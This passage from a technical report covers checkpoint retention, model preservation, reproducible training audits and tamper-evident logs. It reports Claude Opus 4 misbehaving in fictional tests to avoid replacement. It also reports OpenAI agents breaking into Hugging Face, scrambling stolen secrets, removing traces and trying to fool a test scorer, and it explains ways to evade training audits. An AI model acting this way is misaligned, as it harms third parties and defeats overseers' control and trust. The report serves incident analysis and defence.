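| Latest six and the last seven daily saves | None | 55.5 days |
| The same, with a milestone every ten days | End of day 40 | 15.5 days |
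| Every daily save | End of day 43 | 12.5 days |

Seven daily checkpoints reliably cover a delay of only six days in detecting a fault, because the oldest is between six and seven days old. To cover a 12-day delay, the developer needs 13. The developer should also stop deleting checkpoints as soon as anyone suspects a fault, or the clean copies may expire during the investigation.

Older checkpoints can be further apart than recent ones, because keeping more from each old day would help little. Hourly checkpoints from day 44 would have cut the 12.5 days of repeated work by less than half a day.

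The team also has to find the last clean checkpoint. If it has a test that reveals the damage, it can run the test on the middle daily save, use the result to rule out half the saves, and repeat with the rest. With 55 daily saves, this takes about six tests.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether slow error detection should change the save interval. Saxena and colleagues find that when detection is very slow, the interval should be at least as long as the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains valid, as a first approximation, whatever the delay. The results probably differ because the first suits a system that keeps only its latest checkpoint, which a hidden error would corrupt. A developer that keeps a long history of checkpoints can continue saving every 30 minutes.

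Deliberate tampering requires the longest minimum retention period. RAND's experts said that most long-term state intrusions run for years before discovery, and no daily schedule keeps checkpoints that long. A few milestone checkpoints can be kept that long, which is a good reason to review them after two years rather than delete them automatically.

### The case for deleting and the case for keeping

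Deleting old checkpoints gives a thief fewer copies to choose from, but a thief needs only one late checkpoint. Deleting 90 of 100 checkpoints from the same storage account therefore barely lowers the risk of theft. Deleting the only copy at a poorly guarded site lowers it much more, so developers should start with copies outside the main store, especially late checkpoints saved before safety training.

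Personal data is another reason to delete checkpoints. Models can memorise names, addresses and private messages from their training text, and Guo and Tomlinson note how hard it is to prove that a model has not done so. A company that has to remove someone's data may find it in dozens of old checkpoints as well as in the released model.

However, old checkpoints are often the only way to repair a fault discovered late. Investigators can compare checkpoints from before and after an intrusion to see which weights changed. Researchers use old checkpoints to study when a model acquired an ability, and an auditor may need them to check a developer's account of its training. Most research needs only the 0.8 terabytes of weights, so a developer can drop the optimizer state from copies kept for research and save six-sevenths of the space, although it cannot then resume training from them exactly.

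These reasons support keeping a few widely spaced checkpoints for a long time and promptly deleting the rest, rather than keeping 48 saves from the same day.

### Storage locked against deletion

Ransomware such as ENCFORGE can destroy every copy that a hijacked account has permission to change. Deletion-locked storage prevents files from being deleted or overwritten until a set date. Amazon S3 offers a strict mode that no user can override and a weaker one that specially authorised users can, so an intruder with a stolen administrator login can get around the weaker mode.

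If the example developer locks each daily save for 30 days, it holds 30 locked copies, or 168 terabytes. The lock should last longer than an intruder is likely to stay unnoticed. The lock preserves whatever the program wrote, so an intruder who corrupts new saves for 30 days before demanding a ransom can leave the developer with 30 useless checkpoints. The team therefore has to test some of the locked checkpoints by loading them.

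An intruder may also be able to get around the lock by closing the whole cloud account, or by moving the clock forward on storage that the company runs itself. The locked copies should be in a separate account with different administrators, and so should their keys.

A long retention lock becomes a problem when the developer discovers personal data that it must remove from a locked file. Cryptographic erasure (destroying the file's encryption key) still works, but if the developer can destroy the key quickly, an intruder might be able to as well. Requiring two people to approve the key's destruction, with a waiting period before it takes effect, is a reasonable compromise.

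### Finding and deleting every copy

Deleting a checkpoint usually removes only one reference to the data. Storage with version history keeps the old version, and replicas at other sites may keep theirs. Snapshots preserve earlier states of the disk, and evaluation servers may hold a converted copy in a local cache. Suppose the developer deletes a checkpoint on day 40, when snapshots last 14 days, ordinary backups last 30 and the locked copy has 60 days left. The checkpoint is gone on day 100 at the earliest, because the locked copy remains until then.

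An inventory of checkpoint copies should list each copy's location, format, encryption key, owner, purpose and expiry date, along with the checkpoint's root hash. The simplest way to keep the inventory accurate is to hand out copies only through one program, which adds the entry automatically. An evaluation team might receive a copy for 14 days and have to ask again if it needs longer.

Staff will still make copies by other routes, so the inventory needs checking against independent evidence:

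- The key service's log shows which machines unwrapped a checkpoint's key. A machine with no inventory entry may hold an unlisted copy.
- A search for known file and tensor hashes finds exact copies, including rearranged ones.
- A search for very large files can find quantized copies, which the hash search misses.

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. A developer can show that it deleted every copy in its inventory, that the backups have expired, that attempts to restore the checkpoint fail, and that two people witnessed the destruction of the key. This is good evidence about systems the developer controls. For copies held by a cloud provider or customer, the developer usually has only a signed statement and the right to inspect, and a dishonest customer could sign the statement and keep the weights. Limiting who receives a copy protects the weights better than any certificate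 of deletion.

### Preserving retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it uses significantly inside the company, but not unreleased experiments or intermediate checkpoints.

Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will reduce such behaviour. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

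In a later document on the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic makes an exception to this commitment for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. It also says it will try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still stated the commitment and a hope of making past models public again.

Preserving a model costs far less than running it. At the storage price assumed earlier, the example's 800 gigabytes of weights cost $16 a month per copy, while serving the model takes a group of expensive GPUs. This explains why Anthropic promises in general to preserve its models but not to keep running them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

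Some critics think storing a model's weights doesn't address the main problem. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to taking models out of service at all, because many of them express a strong aversion to it. It is uncertain how much such statements reveal, and Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

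OpenAI has made no comparable promise about GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In July, a coalition of the model's admirers asked OpenAI to publish the weights or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026), but this is not evidence that it plans to delete the weights.

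A company's promise to keep model weights for its lifetime ends if the company does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic disappears, and to hold them until publication is safe. Who would control them became a more practical question when Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A successor would need money, a secure site and a legal right to the files, all agreed in advance.

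Keeping model files for decades also takes regular work. Disks wear out within years, and tape can outlast the drives that read it, so staff have to move the files to new media several times. They have to replace encryption keys and ageing ciphers, find new holders for split recovery keys, and keep software that can still run the model.

Regular checks matter more than the number of copies. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of becoming unreadable each year. If nobody checks three copies for 20 years, the chance of losing all of them is about 1 in 27. If staff check every copy once a year and replace the bad ones, that chance falls to about 1 in 6,000. Both figures assume the copies fail independently, which they will not if all three depend on one key, one administrator or one company's survival.

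## What must be kept to reproduce a training run

A developer that keeps only a model's weights cannot resume training exactly where it stopped or show how the weights were produced. Both require other files and records, and routine maintenance often deletes some of these before anyone knows they will be needed.

### Four aims and what each one needs

People mean four different things by reproducing a training run:

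- Loading the same model means restoring weights that behave as they did before.
- Resuming means continuing from a checkpoint without a visible break in the training error.
- Bitwise reproduction means repeating the computation so that every bit of the result is the same.
- Repeating the result means training a new model by the same method and getting the same test scores, within statistical error.

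| What must survive | Loading | Resuming | Bitwise reproduction | Repeating the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final weights | Latest checkpoint | Starting checkpoint, or the seed that generates it | Not needed |
| Optimizer state | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Random-number state | Not needed | Useful | Needed | Not needed; new seeds are better |
| Position in the data | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
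| Training data | Not needed | The unread part | The exact batches | The same data or a similar sample |
| Code | Enough to run the model | A compatible version | The exact version and settings | The method |
| Libraries and kernels (small GPU programs for single operations) | Compatible | Compatible | Exact | Any that work correctly |
| Hardware layout | Any | Any, after re-sharding | The same, unless the software removes the dependence | Any |

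A restored model may answer a prompt differently even though its weights are intact. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to servers processing varying numbers of requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Comparing hashes is therefore a better test of restored weights than comparing answers.

Some records needed to resume training are tiny and easy to forget, such as the run's position in the data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained so that outsiders could repeat any step. Its record of the position in the data holds the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random-number generator that picks the next source, and the text left over for the next batch. Without such a record,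 a restarted run may read some documents twice and skip others. A sudden drop in the training error after a restart can be a sign of repeated documents, because a model does better on text it has already seen.

Many data loaders also change the order of documents when the number of GPUs changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a loader that keeps the batches identical on any number of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays fixed.

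Storage cost is a weak reason to delete the training data. If the example run trains on 9 trillion tokens stored at 4 bytes each, the data takes up 36 terabytes, less than seven full checkpoints.

### Why identical inputs can give different bits

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few.

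A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and a cluster also splits them among GPUs. The order of addition can therefore change with the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the library version or the batch size. Some kernels add each partial sum as soon as it is ready, so two runs on the same machine can differ.

Chips also round at different points. Some calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others also round after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. Random numbers differ too, because each make of chip has its own generator, which produces a different sequence from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

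Small differences grow because every training step builds on the previous one. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model further in a 4-bit number format, on AMD GPUs and on NVIDIA GPUs, with the same starting weights and data. With the manufacturers' ordinary software, the training errors on web text differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% and at most 13%. In a separate test on AMD GPUs alone, the researchers changed the layout after 40 steps. The error differed at the next step, and the gap later reached 4.2%. These gaps are at single steps in 200-step runs, so they do not show that either model was worse.

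### The cost of deterministic training

Deterministic training gives the same bits every time on the same machines with the same software. Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder.

One approach is to fix the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) arranges the additions in a fixed binary tree, so the result does not depend on how many GPUs share a layer. Results can still differ between manufacturers' chips, which round low-precision intermediate results differently. CertiSum instead makes the sums exact, so they are the same regardless of order or chip. It checks whether the chip's ordinary arithmetic is guaranteed to be exact in any order, and recomputes the result with more digits if the check fails. Donaghy and colleagues rewrote every operation to use the same order and rounding rules on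 CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

The table gives measured slowdowns. The figures for NVIDIA's Megatron Core and the binary tree come from a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, and those for serving varying batches come from *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

| What can change without changing the bits | Software | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: training repeats on the same machines | Megatron Core | 2% |
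| Batch size, when serving a model | First public version, from the AI company Thinking Machines | About 61.5% |
| Batch size, when serving a model | LMSYS | About 34% |
| Number of GPUs sharing a layer | Binary tree | 22–63% |
| GPU layout and manufacturer, in training | Rhyner and colleagues | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs |
| Type of chip, in training | Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 to 6.8 times the runtime |

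The baselines differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. CertiSum's slowdown, for example, is relative to inexact 4-bit training, and on the larger inputs CertiSum was still about as fast as ordinary 16-bit training or faster. A 2% slowdown would add less than two days to the 90-day example run, while 5.2 times the runtime would make it 468 days. The added runtime also limited how long Donaghy and colleagues could train. Their model was trained on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B and averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

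General deterministic settings can slow training more than a targeted fix. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) cites a slowdown of 20 to 30% for PyTorch's deterministic mode. Replacing the one operation that caused differences in the paper's small baseline network added about 1% overhead. Faster kernels are also reducing the slowdown. *DASH* (2026) reports speeding up the deterministic backward pass through the attention layers by up to 1.28 times.

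Engineers should test a deterministic mode before relying on it. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a repeated language-model calculation matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one attention routine in an NVIDIA library. Turning that routine off made every position match without slowing the calculation.

Developers want determinism mainly for debugging. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares two production runs bit for bit, because overall measures such as the training error are too noisy to show where a fault began. The first operation whose bits differ shows engineers where to look. The same comparison can expose a chip that silently returns wrong results. Donaghy and colleagues checked each restart from an earlier checkpoint by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. *DeepSeek-V4*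 (2026) describes deterministic kernels throughout the training and serving of a very large model, with "minimal performance overhead" by the developer's own assessment.

### When security and retention rules prevent reproduction

Good security practice can break a reproduction that worked the month before:

| Event | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys a wrapping key | The checkpoints it protected become unreadable | First re-wrap the data keys of any checkpoint still needed, and test the escrow copy |
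| A dataset expires | The replay stops at the first missing batch | Give the data the same expiry date as the checkpoints that depend on it |
| A security update replaces a library | The new kernels add in a different order | Archive the old software and run it only on an isolated machine |
| Log rotation deletes the run's history | Nobody knows about restarts or changed settings | Copy those entries into the checkpoint's signed record first |
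| Someone re-shards a checkpoint | The file hashes no longer match | Compare tensor hashes, and keep a signed record of the conversion |

Software updates can change the results of a training run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that PyTorch guarantees deterministic results only for one release on one platform. Archiving the source code is not enough, because some of the settings that affect results lie outside it. For example, vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide to deterministic training has users remove an attention library and set three environment variables. Developers should therefore save the whole software environment as one image and record the GPU model and layout. An image with known security holes should never go back onto a connected machine, even if this means the run can't be reproduced bit for bit.

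Code also does not record what people did during the run. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which documents a 120-billion-parameter model, treats saved logs and session records as a separate layer of evidence because they show how the checkpoints were produced in more detail than the code can.

Even when the tensor hashes match after re-sharding, training on the new layout can produce different bits. Donaghy and colleagues' audit software avoids this by doing each GPU's work in turn on one device and adding the results in the original cluster's order.

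Deletion should take priority over reproducibility when a law or contract requires it, when the data could harm the people it describes, or when the developer destroys a key to make stolen ciphertext useless. The developer should record what it removed and which training steps had used it, so that a failed replay does not look like fraud.

Deleting a document from the stored training data can often leave most of a run reproducible. Replaying part of a run needs only the data from that part, so the deletion need affect only the steps that read the document. But training software commonly joins documents end to end and cuts the text into equal pieces, so removing one document shifts every later piece. Overwriting the document with a placeholder of the same length keeps the rest in position.

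### Replaying a segment to test a claim

A saved checkpoint lets an auditor test what a developer says about its training without repeating the whole run. The idea dates from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A recent version, *SciCheck* (2026), works like this:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it saves the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the weights at the end.
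2. It hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, so it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor picks segments using random numbers that did not exist before the root was public.
4. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the others.
5. The auditor checks the files against the root, loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the result with the saved end weights.

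SciCheck draws segments after each full pass through the data. Large language models may train on most of their data only once, so the example developer could hold a draw every day. It would store the day's 48 checkpoints until the draw and then keep one, which could also serve as that day's save in the retention schedule. If the replay is exact, a 32-byte hash can replace the end weights. Otherwise the auditor needs the full-precision weights, which add 144 terabytes over the run.

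Replaying 90 of the 4,320 half-hour segments takes about 2.1% of the run's computing power. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, the auditor would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The chance falls to about 60% if 1% of the segments were falsified, and to 2% if only one was. Spot checks are therefore suited to testing claims about the run as a whole, such as its total computing power or main data sources. They are poor at finding a backdoor, because it may need only a few training examples, as Donaghy and colleagues note.

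The proposal is to check every step and divide the work among many people. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so repeating it on one of them would take about 22 minutes. Repeating the whole run on that GPU would take more than three and a half years. Publishing a hash of the training state at every step, so that auditors can compare their results with it, took about 6 seconds a step, or a fifth of the running time.

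An auditor who cannot reproduce the exact bits has to accept small differences, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) shows that this tolerance can let false records pass. Suppose honest segments move the weights by 100 units and the auditor accepts a difference of 1. A dishonest developer can invent checkpoints 0.5 units apart and declare a learning rate so low that the weights also move by less than 0.5 when the auditor repeats the segment. The two results then agree to within 1 unit, whatever data the developer claims to have used. SciCheck counters this by dividing the difference by the distance the weights moved in the segment. A developer could still nudge the weights towards a hidden goal by a little less than the tolerance in every segment. Exact replay prevents this because a single different bit fails the check.

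*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, points out that exact replay and a chain of hashes show that nobody altered the stored record, but not that the software recorded the run accurately in the first place. For model weights, the auditor should confirm that the first checkpoint comes from the declared random seed, because otherwise the run could have started from a model that the developer had secretly trained on other data. If every step from the seed to the final weights is verified, the declared data does produce those weights, but that data may still have been poisoned.

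### Published checkpoints and closed models

What outsiders can do with an open project depends partly on which files it releases. Pythia, a family of research models from 2023, comes with 154 checkpoints per model, which researchers use to study how abilities develop. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage of a 16-billion-parameter model, along with its code and data mixtures. Outsiders can use these to compare the stages or train a similar model, but files alone do not guarantee a bit-for-bit replay of the original run.

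OPEN-1B is the most complete, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, the full dataset and software for repeating any step. At 10 bytes per parameter, its 809 checkpoints would take up about 13 terabytes. But Donaghy and colleagues call their library of reproducible operations proprietary, so auditors who use it must trust the developer's own arithmetic. A second, independent version of the library would make the check stronger.

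Smaller studies can be useful even when their training runs can't be reproduced exactly. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) publishes results that let readers recompute its statistics in minutes on an ordinary processor. Retraining one of its models takes 10 to 11 hours on one GPU, plus time to prepare the data, and the results are not bit-identical across devices.

Exact replay has grown quickly but remains far from frontier scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved it across three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of 23 and 117 million parameters. By 2026, CertiSum had produced matching results on AMD and NVIDIA hardware for an 8-billion-parameter model, but only for 200 steps. The example model is 50 times larger than that and trains for 90 days.

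Closed models are harder to audit without exposing secrets, because the auditor needs the code, the data and full checkpoints, all of which are worth stealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests that individual chips occasionally save and sign a snapshot or hash of their share of the weights, so that a developer could not easily invent a training history afterwards. The paper rated the feasibility of these snapshots as medium and estimated that they were one to five years away.

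## Protecting logs from alteration, disclosure and early deletion

Checkpoints show the state of a model at certain moments. Investigators need logs to learn who opened the model, why it changed between two saves, or what it did in use. An intruder who wants to stay hidden will try to alter or delete the logs.

### Three kinds of log

A developer should store training logs, access logs and records of model activity separately, because different staff need them and they expose different secrets.

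| Log | What it can show | What it cannot show | What it may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | When the training error jumped, a chip failed or someone changed a setting | Whether the chips computed correctly | Research methods, such as learning rates and data mixtures |
| Access to weights and keys | Which account opened which checkpoint, and when | Who was using the account, or what happened to the weights after decryption | Staff names, unreleased models and the location of valuable files |
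| Model inputs, outputs and agents' actions | What a model received, answered and tried to do | Whether a command really did what the record shows | Personal data, credentials, customers' secrets and attack techniques |

The key service should write the access log itself, since a program that records its own requests can leave some out. Engineers who run the training use the training logs every day, but they do not need permission to delete access logs. The system should also log each time anyone reads customers' conversations.

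Developers guard records of a model's reasoning because competitors could learn from them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, studied the agents' transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the private version of their report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property.

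The surest way to keep credentials out of a log is never to write them there. Filters that replace anything resembling an access key catch many mistakes but miss encoded secrets. During the Hugging Face break-in, the agents split, scrambled and compressed the data they sent. A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Investigators found four times as many after reproducing the scrambling key. A log may still contain secrets when a search finds none, so it needs encryption and tight access rules.

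### A hash chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. A toy version can use the same kind of arithmetic as the earlier Merkle tree, starting from 0:

new hash = 3 × previous hash + 7 × entry + 1 (mod 101)

Suppose the text of the three entries below corresponds to the numbers 20, 35 and 14. The first hash is 0 + 140 + 1 = 141, which leaves a remainder of 40. An intruder then changes the second entry to blame account B, which changes its number from 35 to 52.

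| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training program saves checkpoint 800 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Account M opens checkpoint 800 | 35 | 63 | 81 |
| 3. Backup of checkpoint 800 finishes | 14 | 86 | 39 |

If the intruder edits only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 81 and sees that the log has 63. If the intruder also replaces 63 with 81, the third hash no longer matches, because it should then be 39 and the log has 86.

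But an intruder who controls the machine can replace the third hash as well. The chain 40, 81, 39 passes every check, and only someone who kept a copy of the original third hash, 86, can tell that it is false. Deleting entries from the end is easier. Without its third entry, the original log ends at 63 and is still a valid chain. SHA-256 would not prevent either attack, since anyone can compute it.

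### Protection against a rewritten chain

One remedy is to add a secret key to each calculation and keep replacing the key. After each entry, or every few minutes, the logging program hashes its current key to get the next one and erases the old one. An auditor keeps the first key elsewhere and can work out all the others from it. An intruder who arrives at 14:07 finds the key for 14:07 and can forge entries from then on, but can't run the hash backwards to get the key for 14:06. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity in 1997. The system journal on most Linux servers offers it as an option, with a new key every 15 minutes by default, so an intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last key change.

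The intruder can still cut off the end of such a log but cannot fill the gap with forged entries, because the keys for that period no longer exist on the machine. If a program writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, the gap will be visible.

Another remedy is to send the latest hash to a separate party at short intervals. In the toy example, an auditor who had received the hash 86 would reject both the rewritten chain and the shortened one. A 32-byte hash every minute adds up to 46 kilobytes a day and reveals nothing about the entries. The recipient should have different administrators and raise an alarm if a hash does not arrive. Entries written since the last hash was sent can still be changed undetected.

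Both methods reveal alteration but don't restore lost entries. To make the entries recoverable, the machine has to send the entries themselves, within seconds, to storage that blocks deletion. The account that writes them there should not have permission to read or delete them.

Proving that one entry belongs to a hash chain of a billion entries takes a hash for every later entry, on average half a billion hashes, or 16 gigabytes. If the log is built as a Merkle tree, the proof takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. A similar number of hashes can prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. Sigstore's public log works this way. A log's operator could still show one tree to its auditors and a different one to its customers, each internally consistent, so the two groups need to compare the root hashes they have received.

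None of this helps if the entry was false when the program first wrote it, or if the program never wrote it.

### Closing and expiring log files

A log that runs for months needs dividing into files, usually one a day. This is also called rotation, and it can break the chain if the software treats each file as a new log. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Close the file with an entry that gives the number of entries, and copy its last hash into the first entry of the next file.
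2. Sign that last hash and send it to the outside recipient.
3. Compress the file, since it will not shrink once encrypted.
4. Encrypt it with its own data key, and hash the encrypted file.
5. When the file expires, destroy the key and delete the file, but keep a short signed record of its dates, entry numbers, first and last hashes and the reason for deletion.

Compressing or encrypting a log file doesn't break the hash chain, because the chain covers the entries rather than the file's bytes. Deleting an expired file doesn't break it either, because a short record left in place of the file still connects the files on either side. An auditor can then see, for example, that 12,000 entries from May 3 expired on schedule, and can distinguish this from a file that went missing.

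Log rotation can lose entries. Logrotate, the common Linux tool for it, has an option that copies a file and then empties the original, and according to its manual, anything written between the two steps may be lost. If entries are numbered consecutively, a gap in the numbers reveals the loss. Files should expire by age rather than by count. If a new file starts whenever the current one reaches a certain size and only the latest 30 are kept, an intruder can push out the old files by flooding the log with harmless events.

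### Removing personal data without breaking the chain

If the chain covers a customer's name directly, deleting the name makes the entry fail its check. The program can instead put only a hash of the name in the chain and store the name separately. Staff can then delete the name and leave the hash.

A plain hash can reveal a deleted field if the data was short or predictable. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a single modern GPU can hash them all within seconds to find the match. The program should therefore add 32 random bytes to each field before hashing it, store those bytes with the field, and delete both together. Nobody can then test guesses against the remaining hash. The developer should also add a new log entry that records who removed the field, when and under which rule. Otherwise, an intruder could present tampering as a privacy request.

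Another method is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and build the hash chain over the ciphertext. Destroying that key makes the customer's text unreadable in every log and backup at once, and every hash still matches. It doesn't affect what other people wrote about the customer in their own conversations, or any text a support team has exported to a spreadsheet.

### How long to keep logs

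Storage cost matters only for logs of prompts and outputs. The example run's key service creates 4,320 data keys, and logging them takes about 2 megabytes at an assumed 500 bytes per entry. A public service that produces a million tokens per second writes about 346 gigabytes of output a day, or 63 terabytes in six months, not counting the prompts.

| Log | Reasonable lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
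| Training | As long as any checkpoint it describes | The checkpoints are hard to interpret without it |
| Access to weights and keys | Five years or more | State intrusions can stay hidden for years |
| Time, account, model version and length of each request | One year | Enough to trace misuse without the text |
| Full text of conversations | 30 days, unless a law, contract or investigation requires more | Most sensitive, and rarely useful later |

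These lifetimes are defaults that the law can lengthen or shorten. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

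These articles cover events in the use of high-risk systems. They do not require a developer to keep its training logs or its record of who opened the weights, and they generally do not require the full text of every conversation. By contrast, European data-protection law allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. A developer can usually comply with both by keeping a record of each event for six months and deleting the conversation text sooner.

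A court can override a deletion schedule immediately. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them, including those that users had deleted because they were private. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt, as were API users who had agreements with OpenAI that it would not store their data.

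OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. In November, the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A service that never stores conversations has nothing to preserve, but one that stores them can keep a promise to delete them only if no court orders otherwise.

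Developers can prepare for narrow legal holds by encrypting conversations with a separate key for each customer and month. They can then suspend destruction of only the keys covered by a court's order. If a single key encrypts a whole day's conversations, the developer can't preserve one customer's conversations without preserving everyone else's from that day. Separate keys would have made little difference under the 2025 order because it was so broad.

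### Which records explained the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in tested logs on both sides, because OpenAI had run the agents and Hugging Face had the servers they entered.

| Record | What it showed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs on an outside server they had used | About 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs |
| Hugging Face's platform and network logs | Effects of those actions on its own systems | Much of the content was unreadable until analysts decoded it |
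| About 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI | Commands and reasoning | Exact times of single actions, and activity lost when containers reset |
| Agents' shared message board at OpenAI | Over 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes |

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's own timeline of the attack. In a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes obtaining the agents' logs while trying to stop the intrusion and matching them with its own server records. This was partly luck, because a more careful attacker would have erased the agents' logs and Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own.

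Others also held copies of fragments, which are useful because neither company can change them. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a threat-monitoring service that listed 544 objects in two public repositories the agents used for storage, and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times cover less than nine hours of the attack. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructed the attack from public evidence, with a section on the agents' attempts to remove traces of their work.

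A record of actions can establish what an agent did, but the agent's purpose may be visible only in the transcripts. Hugging Face worked mainly from commands and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their security test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

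OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later a broader set of 1,196. To check how complete the records were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant agents, measured by share of messages, and a little over 90% of the activity. Any developer can run this test on two of its own logs. The investigators also estimated the missing times of actions and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

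There were so many transcripts that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents to read them, and the investigators warn that these agents made errors they may not have caught. Commercial models refused to analyse attack commands for Hugging Face. According to its July 16 notice, the company instead ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

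Both companies received warnings before they understood what was happening. OpenAI describes an alert on June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff traced it to the same type of security test and advised that the test need not stop. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and preserved its storage, but its incident managers did not recognise the significance of the agents' message board. noze reports that several monitoring tools at Hugging Face raised signals, but nobody combined them in time. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

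OpenAI connected the two events only on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they had already been revoked.

### False entries in genuine transcripts

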